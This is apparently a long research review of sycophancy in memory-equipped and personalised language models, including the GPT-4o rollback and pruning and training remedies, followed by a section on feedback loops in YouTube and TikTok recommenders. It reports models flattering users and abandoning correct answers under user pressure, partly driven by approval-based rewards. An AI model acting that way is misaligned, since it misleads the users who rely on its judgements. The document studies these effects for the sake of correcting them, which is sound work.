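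Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied the stakes. On average, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by about the same amount when the stakes were high (6.99 points) as when they were moderate (6.94 points), whereas a careful adviser would be slower to give way when a mistake could harm the user's health or savings.

The user's message was associated with a much larger difference than the profile was. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages in which users seemed to want validation, but with only 14% of those in which users invited criticism. The two groups of messages may have differed in other ways too. Still, asking the model to "be brutally honest" probably reduces flattery of the founder by more than her profile increases it.

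### One short note

Real memory systems often keep only a few facts or opinions from each conversation, not the tidy profiles these experiments used. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how this loss of context affects a model's answers. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant, then asked a model a question on which the misconception would mislead it. The model saw either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had kept from it.

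The measure is the share of originally correct answers that switched to the user's wrong one. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions with a clear consensus answer, this share was 5.7% with the full conversation, 18.1% with the memory system Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rates stayed below 4%. Mem0 had the worst effect on the moral questions while supplying the least text, an average of 1.3 memories and 47 tokens, or about two sentences.

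Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to extraction, because the systems tend to keep what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant had argued against the misconception in the original conversation, sycophancy fell from 25% to 16% with Zep, but only from 44% to 42% with Mem0. When the user had also admitted the mistake, it fell to 7% with Mem0. A note such as "User believes the forecast is conservative" would stay in memory even after the assistant had shown the founder at length that it wasn't, unless she said so herself.

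This helps explain why profiles had more effect than transcripts for the students in Jain and colleagues' study. Profiles usually leave out the model's past disagreements with the user, which transcripts show. How the information is presented probably matters too. Bensal and colleagues found that the prompt used to present the memories raised sycophancy, though by less than the memories themselves.

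*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader problem that includes sycophancy. Its 1,700 test questions, based on long dialogues involving 20 speakers, check whether a model brings up personal facts where they don't belong, repeats the same facts too often, or gives in to the user's errors. Adding memory to a model lowered its overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The drop was smallest with plain retrieval of past passages and largest with more elaborate systems, which summarise the user or connect events into a richer picture.

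Plain retrieval alone, though, caused most of the increase in sycophancy. Averaged across the three kinds of sycophancy question, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 without memory and 36 with plain retrieval, MemU or MemOS. Qwen3-32B scored 74 without memory, 49 with plain retrieval, 40 with MemU and 43 with MemOS. The systems differed more on irrelevance, where GPT-4o-mini scored nearly 100 without memory, 68 with plain retrieval, 38 with MemU and 40 with MemOS. Richer memory therefore made the models much more intrusive but added less to their sycophancy, and almost nothing to GPT-4o-mini's.

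Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems returned something even when no stored memory was relevant, and that the models gave memories more than twice as much attention, per token, as the user's question. Attention is only a rough guide to what shapes an answer, but the models do seem to treat a memory's presence as a reason to use it. *Memadapter* (2026) points out that a memory can be related to a question without being valid evidence for the answer, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) scores models separately on judging relevance and judging validity. The founder's love of her product is relevant to a question about its sales prospects and is a good reason to phrase the answer kindly, but it isn't evidence of how many units she will sell.

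### Advisers and opponents

Kelley and Riedl found that personal information can also make a model more independent. They gave nine models questions with and without a short, randomly assigned description of the user, which covered age, education, personality and similar traits. They didn't tell the models what to do with the description. A judge model compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

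On requests for personal advice, the judge rated the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. If the founder asks how to make her partner work harder, a model that knows something about her is more likely to ask whether the partner's effort is the problem.

This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions were random and often unrelated to the question. A model could challenge the framing just by turning the question into one about the user's personality. The founder wouldn't necessarily benefit from hearing that the real problem is her low agreeableness, not her partner's laziness.

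In debates, personal information had the opposite effect. The models first argued for a position, and then the user agreed or disagreed. When the models had a description of the user, their answers were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. In a check on Qwen3 235B, demographic details alone made the model more open, while neutral text with no personal relevance had no effect.

Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the role the model takes on. As an adviser, it uses personal facts to diagnose the problem, while as a debating partner it uses them to find common ground. That fits their results, but they compared different tasks rather than different roles within the same task, so another difference between the tasks could be responsible.

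In another experiment, two Qwen3 models argued for ten rounds. Knowing the challenger's description didn't make the defending model change its position more often. It did change more often when the challenger argued from personal experience, and when it was defending a user's long-term goal against something she wanted now, such as avoiding injury when she wanted an extreme workout. A user's personal experience gives the model some new evidence, so a small shift is reasonable. But an assistant that gives in to a few good stories will abandon a user's considered preference for a momentary one whenever she is eloquent enough.

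Kelley and Riedl's results contradict those of Jain and colleagues on one point. Both teams used Reddit quarrels in which the forum had blamed the poster. Profiles made three of Jain and colleagues' models much less likely to suggest any fault on the poster's part, while Kelley and Riedl found no effect on how their models assigned responsibility. The models and measures differed, but the most likely reason is that only Jain and colleagues used profiles distilled from real conversations and a prompt asking the model to personalise. If the prompt caused the difference, developers could fix much of the problem by rewording it. No study in this group has tested this by giving models the same profile with and without the instruction.

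### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a sycophantic assistant had less to do with knowledge of individual users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

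OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later explained that the update had introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

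A thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone at the time, a weakness it shares with session length in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a media platform. OpenAI's final check before the release had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions.

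In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The later experiments provide such evidence for other memory systems, but not for ChatGPT's own, which outside researchers can't test through OpenAI's API. The company's proposed remedies included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction and, perhaps surprisingly, more personalisation. The personalisation it described was mostly user control, such as a choice of personalities, which carries less risk than a profile the system infers.

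The update changed the model's weights, so it made ChatGPT more flattering even to people it had no information about. In Bayesian terms, it moved the prior. Human feedback may not always move the prior in this direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak tendency for people to prefer the more agreeable answer in three public collections of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

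Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, which people ought to prefer. The preference for agreement with unsound claims varied with who was rating and what they had been asked to do. When users made unsound moral claims, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for whichever answer they like, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study differing values. Even if ratings rewarded only warranted agreement, a model might learn from them to agree with users whether or not they are right.

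Automated feedback can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on instructions of this kind agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

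### Model judges and invented users

Bensal and colleagues counted answers to multiple-choice questions, but the other researchers relied mostly on models to recognise sycophancy. Jain and colleagues' judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 answers, and in all 24 of its errors it marked agreement as inappropriate when most of the people didn't.

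If a judge makes errors at random, the difference between two conditions will look smaller than it is. A bigger problem is a judge that makes different errors when the model has personal information. In Kelley and Riedl's results, personal information makes answers more sympathetic, and a judge might mistake sympathy for agreement. That mistake could explain an effect of a few points, but it is very unlikely to explain one of 45 points.

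Every study except Jain and colleagues' is weakened by its use of invented users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect their figures to be too high for ordinary use, because fictional users reveal their preferences more clearly and consistently than real people do. The students' profiles produced larger effects than the fictional ones, so the effect isn't confined to invented users, but thirty-eight students and ten quarrels are a small basis for a general figure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so we don't know whether reasoning would have helped.

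### Inference or reaction?

If a model were inferring what a user values and acting on it, the effect of personal information should depend on whose it is and what it contains. Perspective sycophancy fits this pattern, since the political explanations given to students moved towards their views only when the model could tell what those views were. Agreement sycophancy mostly doesn't fit, because it rose with artificial chats and with strangers' conversations, and it had no clear relation to how well the model understood the student's personality.

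Personal text may increase agreement partly by making it more obvious that somebody is there, a possible reason supported by Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) in *No Matter Who You Are*. They trained a model to answer a speaker labelled "John" instead of "user", and found it about as sycophantic towards names it had not seen in training. They also found patterns inside two small open models that signal that there is someone to talk to. Strengthening one of these patterns in Gemma 2 raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under challenge from 75% to 85%. Such changes had no comparable effect in versions of the models without assistant training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a broader explanation, that models are generally ready to revise their answers in light of whatever they read, including what the user says.

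Some evidence suggests that models also respond to what a user seems to want. Kelley and Riedl found that models were more open in debate with users whose descriptions suggested they liked validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two judges score each fictional user's profile on the same trait, from welcoming being shown wrong to finding disagreement uncomfortable. Seeing the profile multiplied a model's odds of inappropriate agreement by about 1.6 overall. This multiplier was only about 7% higher for a user one standard deviation keener on validation. The researchers didn't vary this trait experimentally, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the models appear to have adjusted a little to what each user wanted while agreeing more with nearly everyone.

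If so, the founder's profile could correctly record that she values blunt criticism of her plan, and its presence could still make the assistant less likely to tell her that the forecast is wrong. Making the assistant slower to settle on a hypothesis about her values wouldn't help, because the hypothesis was right.

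## Can an assistant resist weak signals without ignoring good ones?

The assistant in that case should stay blunt, as the founder wants, and give less weight to her opinion of the forecast. She may express both the preference and the opinion in one message, such as "Be brutally honest. I'm sure we'll sell 10,000 units in the first year." The request is strong evidence of what she wants, but her prediction is weak evidence about the market.

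Some invented numbers show how much the two sentences differ as evidence. Suppose 30% of people who want a blunt review tonight would write the first sentence, compared with 1% of people who don't. The first sentence then multiplies the odds that she wants one by 30. Suppose also that a quarter of such forecasts are sound, and that 90% of founders with a sound forecast say they are sure of it, compared with 80% of founders with an unsound one. Her second sentence then multiplies the odds that the forecast is sound by only 1.125, which raises the probability from 25% to 27%.

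The assistant can therefore adopt her preference at once and barely change its view of the forecast. Her preference also gives the assistant a reason to tell her plainly that 10,000 looks too high. If she adds that two supermarkets have signed orders for 6,000 units, the assistant should change its view a lot, because founders with unsound forecasts rarely have such orders.

Her message is also good evidence of what she believes, whether or not she is right. Models can confuse what a user believes with what is true. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. In many of their written chains of reasoning, the models checked whether X was true.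 An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, so the models could usually answer correctly once the question was clear. An assistant that keeps notes also needs to separate belief from fact. "Expects to sell 10,000 units" accurately records the founder's view even if the forecast is hopeless.

A model can also go along with a factual claim it would otherwise dispute when the claim is part of a request for work. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent opinion, excluding prompts that offered new evidence. A score of 20 means the model moves a fifth as far as the user, on a log-odds scale. In conversation, the current flagship models scored between about 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2). When the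 user set a task that took a stance on the claim, and the claim's truth clearly mattered to the task, the scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19.

If a user seems 90% sure of a claim that a model would otherwise give a 50% chance, a model with a score of 19 would express about 60% confidence in it, and one with a score of 70 about 82%. The founder may therefore get a frank answer if she asks whether she will sell 10,000 units, but three confident paragraphs based on that number if she asks for a summary to send to investors.

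### When a statement is about both

Some statements combine a preference with a factual belief, and the assistant has to separate the two. A patient might say she won't take a drug because one person in five gets a bad rash from it. She decides how much a rash matters to her, but if the true figure is one in 500, her refusal is poor evidence of what she would choose if she knew that. The assistant should correct the figure and ask again. If she still refuses, it has learned something about her values, or at least that she has another reason. Storing "Refuses medication" after her first message would record a decision based on a wrong figure as a preference.

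Self-assessments can be more reliable about some things than others. When the founder says "I handle criticism well," she is partly reporting how criticism feels, which she knows better than anyone. She is also predicting what she will do after a harsh review, and if she stopped reading the last two halfway through, that is better evidence than her prediction. If she says "I'm good with numbers," the assistant may use that to decide how much to explain, but it should check her sums just as carefully.

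Moral views are the hardest case, because people disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. If the founder says it would be wrong to lay off her brother, an assistant helping her cut costs can treat her view as a limit on the plan and look for savings elsewhere, without deciding whether she is right. If she asks whether she was right to shout at her business partner, she is asking for a judgement, and the partner has a stake in the answer too. Her own opinion is then weak evidence, but it still has some value because she was there and knows what he said first.

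Claims like these are hard to check, and models seem to yield more when checking is hard. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models almost always held on to "anchored facts", whatever pressure the user applied. On puzzles, the models adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. The style of pressure mattered much less. Plain repetition succeeded 15% of the time, and fallacies and emotional appeals slightly less often. If the pattern extends beyond puzzles, an assistant is most likely to give way on subjects like next year's sales or a quarrel described by one side, because it can't work out the truth for itself.

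### Who makes the claim, and who sees the answer

People usually explain sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose a broader explanation, that models are generally ready to revise their answers. They tested this on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), using multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing a tempting wrong option, and varied who the sentence was attributed to.

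A user's unsupported "I believe the answer is C" swayed the models more than the same claim from an unnamed friend. But a professor, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool swayed them far more than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source, which they would not have done if they always deferred to the user.

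The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks showed that the models could distinguish the two cases and act on the difference. This is good evidence that the models were not using flattery to please whoever was watching. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training for approval produced the habit of deferring to users, because a habit can persist without an audience. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any effect of the audience.

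If deference to users is part of a general readiness to revise, models that defer less should also learn less from good sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions that the models had already answered. For half, the models had answered correctly and then saw a false claim. For the other half, they had answered incorrectly and then saw a true one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

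Sonnet 5's odds of adopting a suggestion were about 14 times as high when it came from a credible source as when the same suggestion came from a user, while Opus 5's were only about 1.4 times as high. Opus 5's resistance to users therefore seems to come mostly from a reluctance to change its answers at all, and a test of sycophancy alone would miss this and make it look much better than Sonnet 5. Some reluctance is reasonable in a model that has good grounds for its first answer, but on half of these questions the first answer was wrong.

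Differences between models could have many causes, so the researchers also changed one model at a time by adding system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. The prompts didn't mention other sources, but the models followed both users and credible sources less. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. This doesn't mean that they were equal in size, so such a prompt might still do more good than harm, but a developer who measured only how much less the models followed users would overestimate the benefit.

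### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to test whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user, estimated which weights contributed most to giving in, and excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers. Then they set 1,000 of the remaining weights, out of several billion, to zero.

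On new questions, Llama abandoned 38% of its correct answers under user pressure, down from 57%, and Qwen abandoned 29%, down from 51%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and coding stayed close to their original levels. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location changed almost nothing.

The examples used to choose which weights to prune contained no reliable sources, but pruning also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. When Llama had the wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, the source raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.1 before pruning and by 2.9 after. Selecting weights using only examples of models following reliable sources gave an overlap of 30% to 39% with the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% for fresh examples of sycophancy and about 1% for plain factual recall. Sycophancy and following reliable sources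 therefore share many weights but not all, so it may be possible to change one without the other.

One result from the same experiments fits less well with the idea that models overvalue evidence. Some prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". A wish isn't evidence that B is correct, yet these prompts made Llama abandon 58% of its correct answers, about as many as statements of belief or doubt did, and made Qwen abandon 74%.

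With a mild instruction to avoid being overly agreeable, Llama could mostly set wishes aside. Their effect fell to 4%, while the effect of beliefs and doubts fell only to 22%. Qwen improved much less, to 42%. The researchers didn't report this test for the frontier models.

### Training a model to stand firm

Training can produce the same trade-off as pruning. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user merely insisted they were wrong. They then tested whether the models would still correct wrong answers when shown a reference note containing the evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task, the rate of giving in to pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate of useful corrections fell by about 50.

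Training on both skills together worked better, improving both in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. This is far from a solution, but it shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Ma and colleagues also presented the same reference notes as the user's own opinion, beginning with "I think". All four models then corrected fewer of their mistakes, and their average correction rates fell by 7 to 15 points. If the founder summarises a market report accurately, an assistant with this habit will learn less from her summary than if she had pasted in the report, though the content is the same. It is sensible to trust a summary somewhat less, since people misremember, but the assistant could also ask her for the report.

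### How far should the model have moved?

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model revises a probability by the right amount, which counting changed answers can't show. The model first estimates how likely a claim is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. From these estimates, Bayes' rule gives the probability the model should assign to the claim after seeing the evidence, and the researchers compare this with the probability it states. They repeat the question with an opinion attached, either the user's ("I believe this because...") or a named stranger's.

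Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to the claim that the founder's business will cover its costs within a year. It is then shown a signed supermarket order, and it estimates that such an order has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The order should raise the probability to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. A model that underreacts might go only to 55%. If the founder then says she believes in the business and the model moves to 65%, its error shrinks from 12 points to 2, although her confidence is almost no evidence for the claim. A model that overreacts to the order and goes to 75% might move to 85% after the same statement, and its error would grow from 8 points to 18.

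Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in most of the six models they compared. Adding a statement of the user's belief reduced GPT-4o-mini's error by about 10 points in cases where the model had moved too little, and increased it by about 10 points where the model had moved too far. Over all cases, the error fell by about one point, which makes social pressure look harmless. A developer who trained a stubborn model to resist that pressure might see its answers get worse, because the sycophancy had been offsetting the stubbornness.

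The stranger's opinion serves as a control, since anyone's opinion may carry some information. The stranger's opinion accounted for about four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total shift towards the user's view and none of Llama 3.2 3B's. Without this control, the whole shift would have counted as sycophancy in both models.

The method needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions about values, and one of its three tasks is judging whether an action is moral. But it tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model with absurd starting views can pass. It also counts any weight given to a person's opinion as error, which is too strict if a thoughtful moral judgement is some evidence. The reported errors combine the moral questions with forecasts of how conversations will end and judgements of what different cultures accept, so they don't show whether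 models behave differently on moral questions.

### Methods that improve both

In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) had more success separating the two kinds of updating. Their method first has the model quote the unsupported pressure and the relevant information in its input. When the model then answers, the method reduces the influence of the quoted pressure and increases that of the quoted information. It requires no training, only access to the model's internal workings.

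In the hardest test, a passage supported one answer while the user insisted on another, and both differed from the model's own. Qwen3.5 9B originally followed the passage 44% of the time and the user 22.5%. With the method, it followed the passage 58% of the time and the user 5.5%. Accuracy didn't fall when the user was right. Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen words made the model worse at distinguishing the passage from the user's pressure, so the improvement depended on sorting the input correctly. Most of the remaining errors probably came from the model keeping its original answer, which it did nearly as often as before.

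He and colleagues also tried a much simpler remedy, a system prompt that explained the difference between supplied information and unsupported claims. The table shows how often each model adopted the passage's answer when it received both the passage and the user's conflicting claim after giving its first answer.

| Model | Unmodified | With the prompt | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 43% | 51% | 64% |
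| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 53% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39% | 47% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31% | 61% | 75% |

The prompt helped every model, while the warnings that Shapira and colleagues used made models less responsive to good sources. The comparison is only suggestive because the tests and models differ, but the warnings probably did worse because they told models to distrust the user without telling them what to trust. An instruction such as "check her figures, and change your mind if she shows you an order" is better than "don't just agree with her".

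The benchmark always treats following the passage as correct, even though the researchers deliberately altered it to support a false answer. A model could therefore score well by believing every document it receives, which would be a poor trait in an assistant reading a founder's optimistic slides. He and colleagues leave judging a document's credibility to future work.

Atwell and colleagues tried training instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent probabilities. Before training, the user's opinion influenced the model more than a stranger's did, by 1.16 in log-odds. Training cut that gap to 0.12 and also reduced the model's errors by the Bayesian standard. But the gap narrowed partly because the stranger's influence rose, from about zero to 0.66.

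### From facts to values

Nearly all this evidence concerns questions whose answers don't depend on the user. For those questions, the models are roughly right to rank textbooks above users. For questions about what the founder wants, they should rank her first. A professor's claim that most entrepreneurs do better with encouragement is a reasonable starting estimate, but the founder's own statement that she wants bluntness is the best available evidence of her preferences. An assistant that applied its factual ranking here would put the professor's generalization ahead of her request.

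The method of sorting pressure from information could go wrong in the same way. "I want this to be blunt" comes from the user and cites no evidence, so the method, if applied carelessly, might treat it as pressure and reduce its influence. A version for personal assistants would need a third category for statements of what the user wants. These statements should strongly influence the answer's manner and aims, but not its facts.

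It is also unclear whether reducing deference on facts would make an assistant less responsive to preferences. Results from the pruned models hint that it might not. Shapira and colleagues tested them on other kinds of sycophancy and found no consistent change. The share of feedback that was too positive stayed at about 50% in Llama and rose from 42% to 48% in Qwen. Llama's rate of reversing its moral judgements under pressure fell from 33% to 28%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Deference on facts and deference on personal matters may therefore depend on largely different mechanisms. If so, an assistant could resist false claims and still defer somewhat on personal matters, but reducing its agreement with false claims wouldn't stop it from overpraising poor work. None of these tests measured whether the pruned models still followed a user's stated preferences.

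Researchers could easily build a direct test from the existing ones. The founder would ask for blunt feedback while a professor says that people like her prefer tact. She would then forecast 10,000 sales while the professor forecasts 2,000. A good assistant would follow her on the tone and lean towards the professor on the sales. An assistant that followed the professor on both would ignore what she wants, but would still score extremely well on most current tests of sycophancy.

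## Does fast personalisation narrow what a person sees?

An assistant that passed that test could still narrow what the founder sees, even if it guessed right about her every time. Designers of recommender systems met this problem first. Their systems show each user a tiny part of a huge catalogue, and what users see can change what they later want.

### When interest feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) described the process as a loop in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. A user has some level of interest in each kind of item, and the system shows her what it predicts she will click. In the worrying case, clicking an item slightly raises her interest in that kind of item, and ignoring it lowers her interest. The system then updates its predictions, and the loop repeats. The researchers asked when such a loop makes a user's interest drift without limit from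 its starting level. They also distinguished the user's part in the loop (the echo chamber) from the system's part (the filter bubble).

To see the user's part alone, suppose the system shows one kind of item every time, such as stories about failed businesses. In the simplest version, her interest changes by the same rule at each showing:

next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b

Starting from an interest of μ₀, this gives, after t showings:

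interest = (μ₀ + b/k) × (1 + k)^t − b/k

In this example, k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, both invented values. Each story adds a tenth of her current interest and subtracts 0.1 because she is slightly more bored. The two effects cancel when her interest is 1. The table shows two users, one who starts just above 1 and one who starts just below. The chance of a click is calculated with the formula from the researchers' simulations, 1/(1 + e^(−interest)).

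| Stories shown | First user's interest | Chance of a click | Second user's interest | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 77% | 0.80 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.52 | 82% | 0.48 | 62% |
| 20 | 2.35 | 91% | −0.35 | 41% |
| 30 | 4.49 | 99% | −2.49 | 8% |

On the first day, a designer would see little difference between these two users. After both have seen the same thirty stories, one clicks on nearly everything and the other on almost nothing.

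If we reverse the signs, so that k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, both users end up within 0.01 of an interest of 1, and they would eventually get there from any starting point. The alarming result therefore depends on the assumption that interest reinforces itself. Jiang and colleagues didn't test that assumption on people. In their account, the user's own psychology determines whether her interest runs away, and the recommender can only change how fast it does.

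A user's interest also rises and falls by chance, and two proven results cover this case. The first is that interest will sooner or later pass any limit, provided it always has some chance of rising when it is high and of falling when it is low. This holds even for a user whose interest nearly always returns to normal and rarely strays far. The second is that interest goes to an extreme and stays there, but this requires stronger reinforcement. Each showing must raise interest on average by at least some fixed amount once it is high enough, and lower it on average by at least as much once it is low enough.

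### Why perfect predictions narrow fastest

To study the system's role, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who was shown five items per round, drawn from 100 kinds, over 5,000 rounds. They compared several ways of picking the five. One system had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the top five items. Two standard learning methods estimated her interests from her clicks. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for her interest in each item, updated from her clicks. It draws a random value from each distribution and shows the items with the highest values. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to the scores of items it has rarely shown.

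The system with perfect knowledge drove interests to extremes faster than either learning method, and UCB was the slower of those two. Random selection was by far the slowest, but it also pushed interests apart eventually. Under every system except random selection, the items shown soon narrowed to the five that exposure reinforced most.

So better predictions don't solve this problem. The perfect system always knew what the user wanted at that moment, yet it narrowed her feed sooner than the learning systems, which kept the feed varied only while they were still learning. The researchers also tested a system that knew which items would grow on the user most. It narrowed her feed fastest and collected the most clicks in the long run, which gives a company that wants clicks a reason to change what its users like.

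The argument that perfect accuracy is fastest also assumes that the items which grow on the user most quickly will eventually become her top interests, which may not happen. Suppose her interest in cookery videos is 1.0 and hardly changes with exposure, while her interest in videos of political arguments starts at 0.9, rises by 0.01 each time she clicks on one and falls by 0.01 each time she ignores one. A perfectly accurate system with room for one video always shows cookery, so her interest in political arguments never grows. If the system's choices are slightly random, it sometimes shows a political argument. Once she has clicked on ten more of these than she has ignored, they interest her as much as cookery does.

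Random exploration can speed up the process it is supposed to slow down. In the simulations, adding a little randomness to the perfect system made interests run away faster. Adding more slowed the process again, because the system spread what it showed over more items.

A growing stock of items can help because, with enough new items, the system can limit how often it shows any one of them. With a fixed stock, it must keep repeating at least one item forever. But growth helps only if the system does limit repetition. UCB, which must try each new item before returning to old favourites, almost stopped driving interests to extremes even when the stock grew fairly slowly. Thompson sampling needed faster growth, and the perfect system drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

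New items also have to appeal to different interests to broaden what a user sees. The model treats her interest in each item as separate from her interest in the rest, but a thousand new videos about failed businesses may all feed the same interest.

### How quickly YouTube's recommendations changed

The theory predicts what would happen if interests reinforced themselves. Researchers mostly use automated accounts to find out what real systems do. These accounts can show how a feed responds to what an account watches, but they have no interests, so they can't show whether the feed would change a person's.

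*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots to replay the viewing histories of real Americans. In one experiment, bots followed the histories of people who watched a lot of far-right news, some for 30 videos and others for 120, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate news. In the sidebar, which suggests videos next to the current one, the partisan slant disappeared within roughly 30 videos of the switch, however long the earlier history. On the homepage, the average slant also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right suggestions still appeared after 90, and the slant faded more slowly after the longer history.

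The sidebar behaved much like the constant-gain filter described earlier, in which old signals lose weight at the same rate however many there were. If the old signals kept 5% of their weight after 30 new videos, the gain would be about 0.1. After the same 30 videos, a plain average would still give 120 old videos 80% of the weight, and 30 old videos 50%. The homepage seems to have been somewhere between the constant-gain filter and the plain average.

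Another experiment compared what people went on to watch with what they would have watched by following the recommendations. Accounts copied 125 real histories for 60 videos, and then some of them followed YouTube's recommendations instead. On average, the videos those accounts played were less partisan than the ones the people went on to watch, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. This held even after a burst of several highly partisan videos in a row. Such bursts predicted more partisan viewing later, but apparently because the person's taste had changed, not because YouTube had adjusted its recommendations too strongly.

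This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing people towards extremes in early 2023, when the experiments ran. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube changed its system in 2019, and about the current system. The accounts also went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days. The researchers chose the moderate videos for them, whereas a real person who wants a different feed first has to find 30 such videos and prefer them to what the homepage offers.

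### Telling TikTok to stop

TikTok's main feed learns largely from what people watch, even if they never follow or like anything. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the feed adapts in the mobile app. The study's accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic.

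The researchers then copied each account's history to new accounts and had these reject the topic for another 200 videos. Some skipped every video, while others watched the videos on the topic but marked each one "Not Interested". Finally, half of the accounts started watching the topic again while the others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the accounts that had started watching again received significantly more videos on the topic than those still rejecting it.

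| Topic | Share of feed with no interest shown | Share after watching the topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Betting videos went from about one in seventy to nearly one in two. Rejecting a topic also changed the feed. In a preliminary test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that used "Not Interested", which was statistically indistinguishable from its share for an account with no history. In the main experiment, "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. To find the option, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

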